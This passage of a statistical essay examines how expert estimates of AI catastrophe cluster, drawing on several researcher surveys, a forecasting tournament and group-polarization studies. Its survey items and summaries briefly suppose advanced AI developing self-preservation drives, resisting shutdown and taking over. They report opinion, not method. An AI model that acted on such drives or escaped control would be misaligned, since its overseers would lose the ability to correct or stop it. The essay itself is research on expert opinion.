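Heaping also makes medians jump. Another 661 respondents answered a narrower question, about human inability to control AI leading to the same outcome. Here 51% gave 10% or more, which moved the median up to 10%. Anyone who compared only the medians would conclude that researchers think loss of control twice as likely as all AI catastrophes put together, though the shares at 10% or more differ by just four points. (Grace and colleagues describe these shares as "greater than 10%" in one passage and "at least 10%" in another, and only the second fits the medians.)

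Something similar seems to have happened between surveys. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Over all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with a share that works out at about 47% in 2023. That shift of four or five points was enough to move the median from the heap of answers at 5% to the heap at 10%.

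Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents gave an estimate of 25% or more, which leaves 49% below 10% and 25% between 10% and 25%. From lowest to highest, the three bands hold 4.9%, 1.7% and 0.3% of respondents per percentage point of the scale. This steady decline shows no sign of a second peak, though bands this broad could hide one.

Answers of exactly zero are another difficulty, because they have no finite log-odds. The middle 90% of the 2023 respondents' answers starts at 0%, so at least 5% of respondents gave that answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, also collected some zeros. Replacing these zeros with 0.01% puts at least 66 people at log-odds of −9.2, far below the −4.6 of anyone who said 1%. They might look like a camp of extreme optimists, but their distance from everyone else depends on the replacement value the analyst chose.

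Hopeful and fearful respondents also overlap a good deal, which would be unlikely if they formed two separate groups. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

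Kauk also put the general question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered much more tightly than people's. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the human figure. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published human estimates, including expert polls, so their agreement doesn't show that their estimates are better informed.

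Asking people to choose a range instead of giving a number would remove the heaps, but it would bring back the problem with the LessWrong poll. The ranges may also influence the answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question by choosing a range. The median answer was 40–60%, compared with 5% among the machine-learning authors. The study lists the ranges as one possible reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, altered wording and two more years of AI progress, so how much the ranges contributed is unknown.

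These surveys of authors barely test one part of the three-camp account, which is whether safety staff at AI companies form a peak of their own. AI Impacts' researchers believe that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented in their survey, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on.

### The Summit poll

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Estimates in the twenties were the most common, but the published summary also describes a secondary cluster at 50% and above, including nine people at 70% or more.

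That second cluster covers half the scale, and anyone in it who answered exactly 50% may have just picked a round number. A rough check is to fit a single bell curve to the quartiles of 14% and 50% in log-odds, where they become −1.82 and 0. The curve has its centre at −0.91 and a standard deviation of 1.35, and it would put about six of the 59 people at 70% or more. Under that curve, nine or more would turn up there by chance about one time in nine. This is weak evidence for a second peak, and it is weaker still because respondents read the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which may not in itself make the future bad.

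No gap separates the Summit's attendees from the machine-learning authors either, although the attendees are clearly more worried. About a quarter of the authors in the 2024 survey gave at least 25%, the Summit's median, and about a quarter of the attendees gave 14% or less. The comparison is rough because the general AI Impacts question has no deadline. Critics of the Summit poll objected that the invitations favoured one intellectual network. If so, the poll can't show whether people outside that network, such as MIRI's staff, form a separate cluster.

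### Two viewpoints or one scale?

Field looked for clusters in what people believe about AI rather than in their probability estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns of the table give average ratings.

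| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
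| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then drew a network that joined two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He based his two viewpoints, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent", on this network. People with the "agent" view expect AI to have self-preservation drives and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

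Such a network can't show whether people fall into two groups. Suppose each person has an underlying level of worry that accounts for 36% of the variance in each answer, and the rest is independent noise. Any two answers will then have a correlation of 0.36 (or −0.36, if worry pushes them in opposite directions), well past Field's threshold of 0.25. This holds whether worry follows a smooth bell curve or takes only two values, one for each camp, so even a survey of a million people couldn't separate the two cases this way. The threshold is also low, because at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

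The percentages in the table are more informative, and they suggest that people don't fall into two separate groups. The "agent" viewpoint includes the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed with that. The "tool" viewpoint includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 43% agreed with that. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

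Safety researchers, who would be the most likely members of a distinct "agent" camp, made up only about 9% of the sample. Field's breakdown by profession is consistent with 86 people (57 academics, 14 in industry, 8 in safety and 7 others), which suggests that about 25 respondents never stated a profession. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship. Their answers differed greatly from other respondents' on whether the risks are overstated, but much less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, the central prediction of the "agent" viewpoint.

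Field's data could answer the question with a different calculation. Adding up each person's ratings of the "tool" and "agent" statements, with the "agent" ratings reversed, would give one score per person, and a dip test could then check those scores for a gap. Sums of several ratings take many values, so heaping would distort them less than it distorts single p(doom) estimates. With only 111 people, though, the test would detect only a wide gap.

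## How close are the estimates inside each camp?

Colleagues can give similar estimates even when estimates across the field are spread out without gaps. Checking this requires knowing where each person works. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey helps because he published the individual answers anonymously, along with each respondent's employer if they chose to give it.

### Safety researchers in 2021

Bensinger ran the survey from 3 to 26 May 2021. He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on to people working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

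Both questions asked how likely a drastic loss of the future's value was, question 1 from too little technical safety research and question 2 from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. To make question 1 concrete, Bensinger suggested comparing our world with one where ten thousand top researchers spend the equivalent of 200 years on AI safety well before AGI arrives. The median answer was 20% for question 1 and 30% for question 2, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

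Even people who knew the field well misjudged how much its researchers agreed. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% probability to a claim much like question 1. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, though opinion may have shifted in the meantime. A forum reader who published predictions before seeing the results guessed too low, expecting means on question 1 of 40% at MIRI and 7% elsewhere. Among people who named an employer, the actual means were 70% and about 19%.

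| Employer | People | Question 1: range | Mean | Question 2: range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 26–98% | 70% | 66–98% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 10–68% | 39% | 15–63% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 8–50% | 19% | 10–56% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 5–25% | 16% | 6–50% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2–25% | 13% | 2–30% | 21% |
| None named | 17 | 3–92% | 33% | 3–95% | 45% |

(The last row leaves out one person's answers, which were ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%.)

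The five MIRI respondents answered 26, 50, 80, 96 and 98% to question 1 and, in the same order, 66, 70, 70, 98 and 96% to question 2. These answers give medians of 80% for question 1 and 70% for question 2, and means of 70% and 80%.

MIRI's respondents were much more pessimistic than other people, but as a group they were not near certainty. Only two of the five were above 80% on either question. The person at 26% on question 1 was one point above the most worried respondent from OpenAI and 72 points below the most worried colleague at MIRI. Part of that gap comes from the question. This person explained that researchers might solve alignment but developers might then apply the solution badly or not at all, which would count towards question 2 but not question 1. The group's figures for extinction alone would presumably have been no higher. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's more recent 99.5%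 whether the rest of MIRI has since moved closer to certainty.

On question 2, all five MIRI respondents gave higher estimates than any of the 22 people who named another employer. The lowest MIRI estimate was 66%, and the highest from the other group was 63%. If employer had nothing to do with the estimates, the five highest would all come from MIRI about once in 80,000 times. But the survey as a whole had no gap between MIRI's estimates and the rest, because people who named no employer gave answers such as 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%.

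Much of the disagreement is due to MIRI. Differences between the five employers account for 55–61% of the variance in the 27 people's estimates, depending on the question and on whether we use percentage points or log-odds. Without MIRI, the share falls to 9–19%. Randomly assigning the remaining 22 people to four groups of the same sizes would give about 14% on average. Outside MIRI, then, knowing where someone worked was almost no help in predicting their estimate, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

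These answers fit the three-camp account poorly. They suggest one distinct camp, whose members disagreed a good deal with each other, and a wide range of opinion everywhere else. Not all six OpenAI respondents gave estimates "in the tens of percent", since one answered about 2% to both questions.

Seventeen researchers at MIRI received the survey, so up to twelve of them either didn't reply or didn't name their employer. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI himself, warned that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced respondents. Many respondents also called their estimates unstable. One, who gave 68% and 63%, added that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the figures by tens of percentage points, so a gap of 20 points between two colleagues may not be much of a disagreement.

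The way people are asked matters too. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a similar survey from August 2020, in which 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers replied, many of them at the same organisations. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Bensinger's question 2 produced higher figures despite leaving out the deliberate misuse of AI. MIRI staff made up a larger share of his respondents, but removing the five who named MIRI lowers his mean only from 40% to 35%. Bensinger suggested the answer format as another possible cause. The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Comparing colleagues within one survey is therefore safer than comparing camps across two.

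### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions to larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments of short-range questions, and the others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. (Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The two numbers are probably the wrong way round, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.)

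In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI later combined the two types in mixed teams. It could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so it rewarded them for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast, which it calls reciprocal scoring.

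| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates widens for later dates when measured in percentage points but narrows when measured in log-odds. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100.

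A blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum used the raw data to examine how much the members of each group disagreed. Half of the superforecasters' estimates for 2100 fall between zero and 0.38%, which looks like close agreement on an ordinary percentage chart. The blogger's logarithmic plot showed wide disagreement. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts were closer together. Apart from two much lower outliers, their estimates ran fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed most closely, with estimates that varied by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

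The blogger concluded that members of the same group differ more from each other than the groups' medians do. The full ranges only weakly support this, because a range grows with the number of people and would exceed the distance between two medians in almost any data. If 88 estimates follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about five standard deviations apart. Two such groups with centres four standard deviations apart would hardly overlap, yet each group's range would still be wider than the distance between the centres. The group of 15 specialists also had fewer chances to include an outlier.

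However, the blogger also calculated standard deviations and the width of the middle half of each group, which don't grow with group size in the same way. By these measures, estimates within a group typically spread over a factor of ten or more, sometimes much more. For 2100, this is larger than the factor of eight between the two medians, so the conclusion holds for the date people quote most. The conclusion is less certain for 2030, where the medians differ by a factor of 200.

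The blogger's scale also makes the AI experts look more united than they are, because it uses the logarithm of the probability. On that scale 50% and 99% look close, since they differ only by a factor of two, but their odds differ by a factor of 99. Going from 0.1% to 99% multiplies the probability by about a thousand and the odds by about 100,000, so a group whose estimates range from "very unlikely" to "nearly certain" looks more divided in log-odds.

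The AI experts' estimates were much further apart for earlier dates, covering about ten orders of magnitude for 2030. A likely reason is that experts who agree about the danger of powerful AI can still disagree about whether anyone could build it within eight years. That disagreement matters much less for estimates about 2100. How closely a camp agrees can therefore depend on the deadline in the question.

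Discussion did little to bring people together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither superforecasters nor experts had materially changed the other side's views. Views within teams also converged very little, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. The paper also reports that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Members of a worried camp may therefore think more people agree with them than actually do, which would help explain why insiders describe the camps as tight.

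Accuracy on shorter-range questions has not settled which group to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The more accurate experts didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the other experts. So we can't dismiss the spread inside either group as the errors of its weaker forecasters.

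### Which camp is tighter?

How close the estimates are can depend on whether they are compared in percentage points or as ratios. One study from 2023 recruited a sceptical group and a concerned group because they disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics' estimates ran from 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, to 3%. The concerned group's ran from 4% to 65%.

| Distance from lowest to highest | Sceptics | Concerned |
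|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3 | 61 |
| Log-odds | 17.2 | 3.8 |
| Highest odds divided by lowest odds | 31 million | 45 |

The concerned group's estimates are about twenty times as spread out as the sceptics' in percentage points, but the sceptics' are more than four times as spread out in log-odds. The highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest estimate in the concerned group differ by only one percentage point, or 0.3 in log-odds. In log-odds, the highest sceptic is much closer to that member of the concerned group than to the lowest sceptic.

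The figure of 17.2 depends on one person's answer, so we shouldn't put much weight on its exact size. The ranking is more reliable, because the sceptics would still be the more divided group in log-odds as long as at least one of them gave an estimate below about 0.07%.

The reversal also occurs in less extreme data. On Bensinger's second question, answers from OpenAI had a range of 28 percentage points and those from FHI had a range of 46, so OpenAI's respondents look more united. In log-odds the ranges are 3.0 and 2.4, so FHI's respondents look more united, even though FHI had more respondents. The answers from MIRI's five respondents had a range of 32 points, close to OpenAI's, but their range of 3.2 in log-odds was the largest of any employer's.

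The concerned group is more divided than the sceptics on expected harm, which is naturally compared in percentage points because it rises in proportion to the probability. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The sceptics' estimates therefore differ by at most 240 million expected deaths, while the concerned group's range from 320 million to 5.2 billion.

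For a particular decision, what matters may be whether the threshold for acting falls inside a group's range of estimates, not how wide that range is on either scale. Suppose one government will fund safety research if the risk exceeds 1%, and another will ban advanced AI if the risk exceeds 50%. The first government would get conflicting advice from the sceptics and the same advice from everyone in the concerned group. The second would get conflicting advice from the concerned group and the same advice from all the sceptics.

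Measured in log-odds, which reflect how people read the evidence, the sceptics are further apart than the concerned group. Raising the lowest sceptic's estimate to the highest sceptic's would take about seven and a half observations that each multiply the odds by ten, compared with fewer than two for the same change in the concerned group. By this measure, the sceptics agree that catastrophe is unlikely but differ on how strong the case against it is.

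Log-odds can also exaggerate disagreement, because people find it hard to express very small probabilities. To test this, FRI asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% among people who gave a percentage, and one in 30 million among people who gave odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The change of format moved the median by about 14 units of log-odds, nearly the full width of the sceptical group. Superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities and are probably harder to sway. Even so, someone who writes "one in a billion" may mean little more than "this won't happen", and may not really disagree with someone who writes "one in a million".

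It therefore makes sense to start with log-odds when judging closeness inside a camp, but to be wary of differences among very small probabilities. The concerned group's range is still wide on that basis, since its highest odds are 45 times its lowest. The sceptics' range is wider, though nobody can measure well by how much.

### Disagreement inside one team

None of Bensinger's respondents named DeepMind as their employer, but later ratings by members of its alignment team show how much they disagreed about the reasons for expecting doom. In 2022 Yudkowsky published 43 arguments that AGI is likely to end in ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August of that year, reports how strongly eight team members agreed or disagreed with each argument.

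The team's summary lists the nine arguments its members most agreed with, the four they most disagreed with and the 16 that most divided them. The members largely agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training an AI towards an objective doesn't ensure that the AI will pursue it. They mostly rejected his claim that someone must carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Some thought that regulation and cooperation could get the world through the dangerous period instead.

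Some of the controversial arguments matter a great deal to anyone's p(doom), including the arguments that countries and companies can't simply agree not to build AGI and that weaker, narrow AI systems won't be enough to make the world safe. In the written comments on the second argument, two people agreed and three disagreed, one of them because narrow AI might help people cooperate. The team also split over whether an advanced AI would think in concepts utterly alien to us. One member thought it would, at least for highly intelligent systems, while another expected AI to arrive at much the same concepts as people.

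These eight people share an employer and a field of research, and all had read the same list. Yet they disagreed about whether cooperation could work, how far anyone will be able to inspect an AI's reasoning and how smoothly its abilities will grow. They also accepted some of the premises that outsiders associate with MIRI, so whether someone believes Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't neatly separate the two camps.

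We can't tell from the ratings how far apart the eight were on p(doom), because nobody asked them for an estimate. Members often accepted an argument as stated but thought it had less serious implications than Yudkowsky did, and a single rating couldn't record both judgments. The published tables also sort the answers to each argument from agreement to disagreement, so a reader can't follow one person from row to row. The same two or three people may have sided with Yudkowsky throughout, which would make them a small camp within the team. Or each member may have agreed with him about different arguments, in which case their overall estimates could have been quite similar.

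The person who ran the survey had not repeated it, but later guessed that the overall pattern still held or that the team had come to disagree somewhat more with the arguments. Other groups had asked for the template, though none seemed to have used it by then. Ratings from MIRI's own staff would have made it possible to check whether the people with the highest estimates also agree most closely about the reasons for them.

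## What does group polarization theory predict?

Experiments on group polarization, which began in the 1960s, suggest that when like-minded people discuss a question, they often move further in the direction they already lean rather than settling near the middle of their original estimates. Such a shift among colleagues who keep discussing AI risk could explain how the field splits into camps. Data on p(doom) could contradict the theory's predictions.

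### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how groups give advice about risk. He described people choosing, for instance, between a secure job and a better-paid one at a company that might fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the riskier option, first alone and then as a group. The groups tended to accept a lower chance than their members had on average when alone, and psychologists named this the risky shift.

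Later experiments supported Stoner's finding but showed that groups don't always become riskier, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. When most members began cautiously, discussion could make the group more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect wasn't confined to risk. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* reports that they had 140 male students in France discuss President de Gaulle and Americans. The students began with a favourable view of de Gaulle and a somewhat hostile view of Americans, and discussion strengthened both.

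David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed this research in 1976, as did Daniel Isenberg in 1986. As Myers and Lamm used the term, a group polarizes only if it has a distinct leaning at the start and discussion strengthens that leaning. A group that starts undecided and ends at one extreme has shifted but not polarized.

### Why a group might move outwards

People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose three researchers each know two reasons to expect catastrophe and one reason not to. They all know the same reassuring reason, but their six alarming reasons are all different. If they start from even odds, and each alarming reason doubles the odds while the reassuring one halves them, each researcher alone reaches odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. After they share what they know, each has six alarming reasons and one reassuring one, so the odds rise to 32 to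 1, or 97%, which is higher than any of them estimated before. This can happen without anyone giving in to pressure or, if the reasons really are independent, making a mistake.

Psychologists call this account persuasive arguments theory. It predicts that people's views stop shifting once they have heard each other's arguments. If the three researchers had all known the same two alarming reasons beforehand, discussion would not have changed their views. Many people in AI safety have read the same books and forum posts, so the theory predicts that newcomers' views will shift more than those of colleagues who have argued for ten years.

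Social comparison, a rival explanation, doesn't require anyone to hear new arguments. Suppose an institute's staff admire people who take the risk seriously. One researcher estimates 60%, assumes her colleagues are at about 50%, and is comfortable being a little more worried than they are. Then she learns they are at 60% too. To stay above the average she moves to 70%, and when her colleagues do the same, the average rises. Psychology Notes HQ's *Group Polarization vs Groupthink* attributes this to people not wanting to look like the least committed person in the group.

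Psychologists argued for years about whether they needed both explanations. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a reply to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, defends the view that arguments are enough. Sanders and Baron thought that comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute, but that arguments contribute more. However, some experiments found polarization when participants exchanged no information, which is hard to explain by arguments alone.

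In the 1980s, John Turner and colleagues offered a third explanation, self-categorization theory. They argued that people who think of themselves as members of a group move towards the position that best represents it, which depends partly on who the rivals are. The member who represents the group best has the highest ratio of average distance from the rival group to average distance from the rest of their own group.

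Suppose four safety researchers at an AI company put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20, 30, 40 and 50%, an average of 35%. Suppose also that the optimists all say 2% and everyone in the near-certain camp says 98%.

| Estimate | Average distance from colleagues | Ratio against optimists | Ratio against near-certain camp | Ratio against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points | 0.90 | 3.90 | 2.40 |
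| 30% | 13.3 points | 2.10 | 5.10 | 3.60 |
| 40% | 13.3 points | 2.85 | 4.35 | 3.60 |
| 50% | 20 points | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

If the four compare themselves only with optimists, the person at 40% represents them best and the group should move up. If they compare themselves only with the near-certain camp, the person at 30% represents them best and the group should move down. If they compare themselves equally with both, the two people represent the group equally well, and it should stay at its average. In *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) likewise used the theory to predict that a group between a risky rival and a cautious one will not polarize.

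Repeating an opinion may also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their views repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Someone who defends a high or low p(doom) in many interviews might therefore move towards a more extreme estimate without learning anything new.

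These explanations differ on whether a person's private opinion changes. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, distinguishes going along with a group to win its approval, which changes what people say, from trusting the group to know the answer, which changes what they believe. An anonymous survey would remove much of the pressure to say what the camp approves of, but it would still record opinions that people hold because they trust their camp.

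### The Colorado experiment

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested polarization with 63 citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They divided the participants into ten groups, each from a single town, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

The groups from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and the groups from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of the same group also came to agree more closely, and the gap between the towns widened. Both changes increased the share of the variance in opinion that lay between the towns.

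Pressure to agree in public can't fully account for this. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a second paper on the experiment, reports that people's anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme and more alike. Someone who had agreed only to avoid conflict could have gone back to their original view on the anonymous form.

The experiment closely parallels the three-camp account, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to p(doom). All the groups were like-minded, so the results can't show how much the change depended on that. The issues were also political, and people can disagree about those because of their values even when they expect the same consequences, whereas a p(doom) is supposed to be a judgement about what will happen.

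Asking people whether discussion has changed their views may not reveal whether it has. Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016), in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, proposed that people underestimate how much even a short discussion polarizes their own attitudes, because they see those attitudes as unbiased. If so, a researcher could sincerely but wrongly deny that her colleagues had influenced her views.

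### When groups discuss probabilities

The closest precedent for discussing p(doom) is a German study from the 1970s. In *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, Lamm and Trommsdorff asked 46 male students at the University of Mannheim for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each of 14 desirable conditions would exist by 2000. These included a work week of 30 hours or less for all wage-earners and peace between Israelis and Arabs.

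A few months later, 33 of the students met in nine groups of three or four. They discussed each item for up to seven minutes, tried to agree on a joint estimate and then gave private estimates again. The other 13 students repeated their estimates without discussion. Lamm and Trommsdorff measured extremity as an estimate's distance from 50%.

| Average distance from 50% | Before discussion | Joint estimate | Private estimate afterwards |
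|---|---|---|---|
| Of the group's average | 19.0 points | 27.9 points | 25.4 points |
| Of individual estimates | 28.2 points | 28.5 points | 28.9 points |

The group averages became clearly more extreme, but the average extremity of the individual estimates barely changed. This can happen when a dissenter pulls the group's average toward the middle of the scale before discussion and then gives in. Suppose four people estimate 10, 20, 20 and 90%. Their average is 35%, which is 15 points from the middle (50%), but their individual estimates are on average 35 points from it. After discussion, the dissenter gives in and all four say 15%. The group's average is now 35 points from the middle, and the individual estimates are still 35 points from it on average.

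Lamm and Trommsdorff had concluded from earlier studies that groups become more extreme mainly because a minority joins the majority. In their own experiment, the students whom others ranked most persuasive changed their estimates the least. Students with more extreme estimates also tended to be more certain at the start, which may have made them more convincing.

A pessimistic camp could become more pessimistic in the same way. For example, the five MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey gave answers from 26% to 98% on the question about too little safety research. If the two lowest had moved to the average of the other three, their mean would have risen from 70% to 91%, with no answer above the existing maximum. An observer who saw only the two means might conclude that the whole institute had become more alarmed.

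The students in Mannheim didn't become more optimistic or more pessimistic overall. Lamm, Trommsdorff and colleagues report in *Group Influences on Success Expectancies Regarding Social Influence Attempts* that discussing undesirable social and political developments, such as worldwide inflation, had no effect on estimates either. AI catastrophe is also an undesirable development for society, so this counts against the idea that simply talking about it raises people's estimates of its likelihood.

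Discussion seems to lower people's estimates of whether a particular plan will succeed. *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan, reported an early version of this finding, using questions about the real chances of success in dilemmas like Stoner's. In a later experiment, Lamm and colleagues had 24 groups of three discuss 16 ways of influencing someone, such as offering to work overtime in the hope of a promotion. The groups became more pessimistic, and in the 20 discussions with usable recordings, 63.5% of the arguments were pessimistic. Groups that used a larger share of pessimistic arguments tended to shift further.

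Polarization alone doesn't explain that shift. In the 57 cases where a group started out clearly optimistic about a tactic, discussion on average left its estimate unchanged, whereas polarization would have made it more optimistic. People discussing a plan may find it easier to list obstacles than reasons it will work. It is speculative to extend this to AI, but if the same holds there, the wording of the question could determine which way estimates move. A group discussing humanity's plan for controlling AI would list obstacles to control and raise its p(doom), while a group discussing how an AI might take over would list obstacles to takeover and lower it.

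Juries show a similar one-way movement. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than their median member had favoured before deliberating. They attribute this to a rhetorical advantage for one side, because arguments for higher awards are easier to make persuasively.

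### Predictions for p(doom)

If members of each camp talk mostly to each other, group polarization should produce the same three changes that occurred in Colorado. Each camp's average should move away from those of the other camps, the spread inside each camp should fall, and the gap between camps should widen. A single survey can't test these predictions because it can't measure change. Repeated surveys need to follow the same people, since a camp's average can move when someone joins or leaves.

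Polarization requires optimists to lower their estimates and pessimists to raise theirs. If an alarming experiment, or a rhetorical advantage like the one in the juries, raised every camp's log-odds by the same amount, the estimates would rise but the camps would be as far apart as before.

The prediction for safety staff at AI companies is much less clear, because it depends on which way a camp at 25% leans. If we measure from the middle of the scale, as in Mannheim, the camp leans towards safety and its estimates should fall. But 25% is several times the median among machine-learning authors, and people who hold that estimate probably think of themselves as worried. They lean towards catastrophe compared with the rest of the field, so by that measure their estimates should rise.

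| Explanation | Camp near 0% | Camp in the tens of percent | Camp near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Down | Towards the side with more new arguments | Up |
| Comparison with colleagues | Down | Towards whatever attitude colleagues admire | Up |
| Contrast with rivals | Down | Little change if it compares itself with both rivals | Up |

Almost any movement in the middle camp would fit one of these explanations, so the camps at the two ends provide a better test, but their estimates have the least room to move. The next table shows a shift of one unit of log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

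| Before | Shift in log-odds | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1 | 0.7% | −1.3 |
| 25% | −1 | 10.9% | −14.1 |
| 25% | +1 | 47.5% | +22.5 |
| 95% | +1 | 98.1% | +3.1 |

The gap between the camps at 2% and 95% grows from 93 to about 97 percentage points, which is easy to miss. In log-odds, it grows from 6.8 to 8.8, but rounding makes even that shift hard to detect. A person who moves from 95% to 98% may still say 95%, and someone at 2% may say 1% both times. Answers of 0% or 100% can't become more extreme.

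Most of the experiments also took place under conditions unlike those in AI safety. They used short discussions, often among students who didn't know each other, and most recorded attitudes on rating scales. Researchers in the same camp may have been talking for ten years or more. They could have polarized long before anyone surveyed them and then stabilized, so a lack of movement today would be only weak evidence that polarization never happened. But according to EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that groups are more likely to polarize when a topic matters to them personally, so people who have built careers around AI risk might polarize more than students would.

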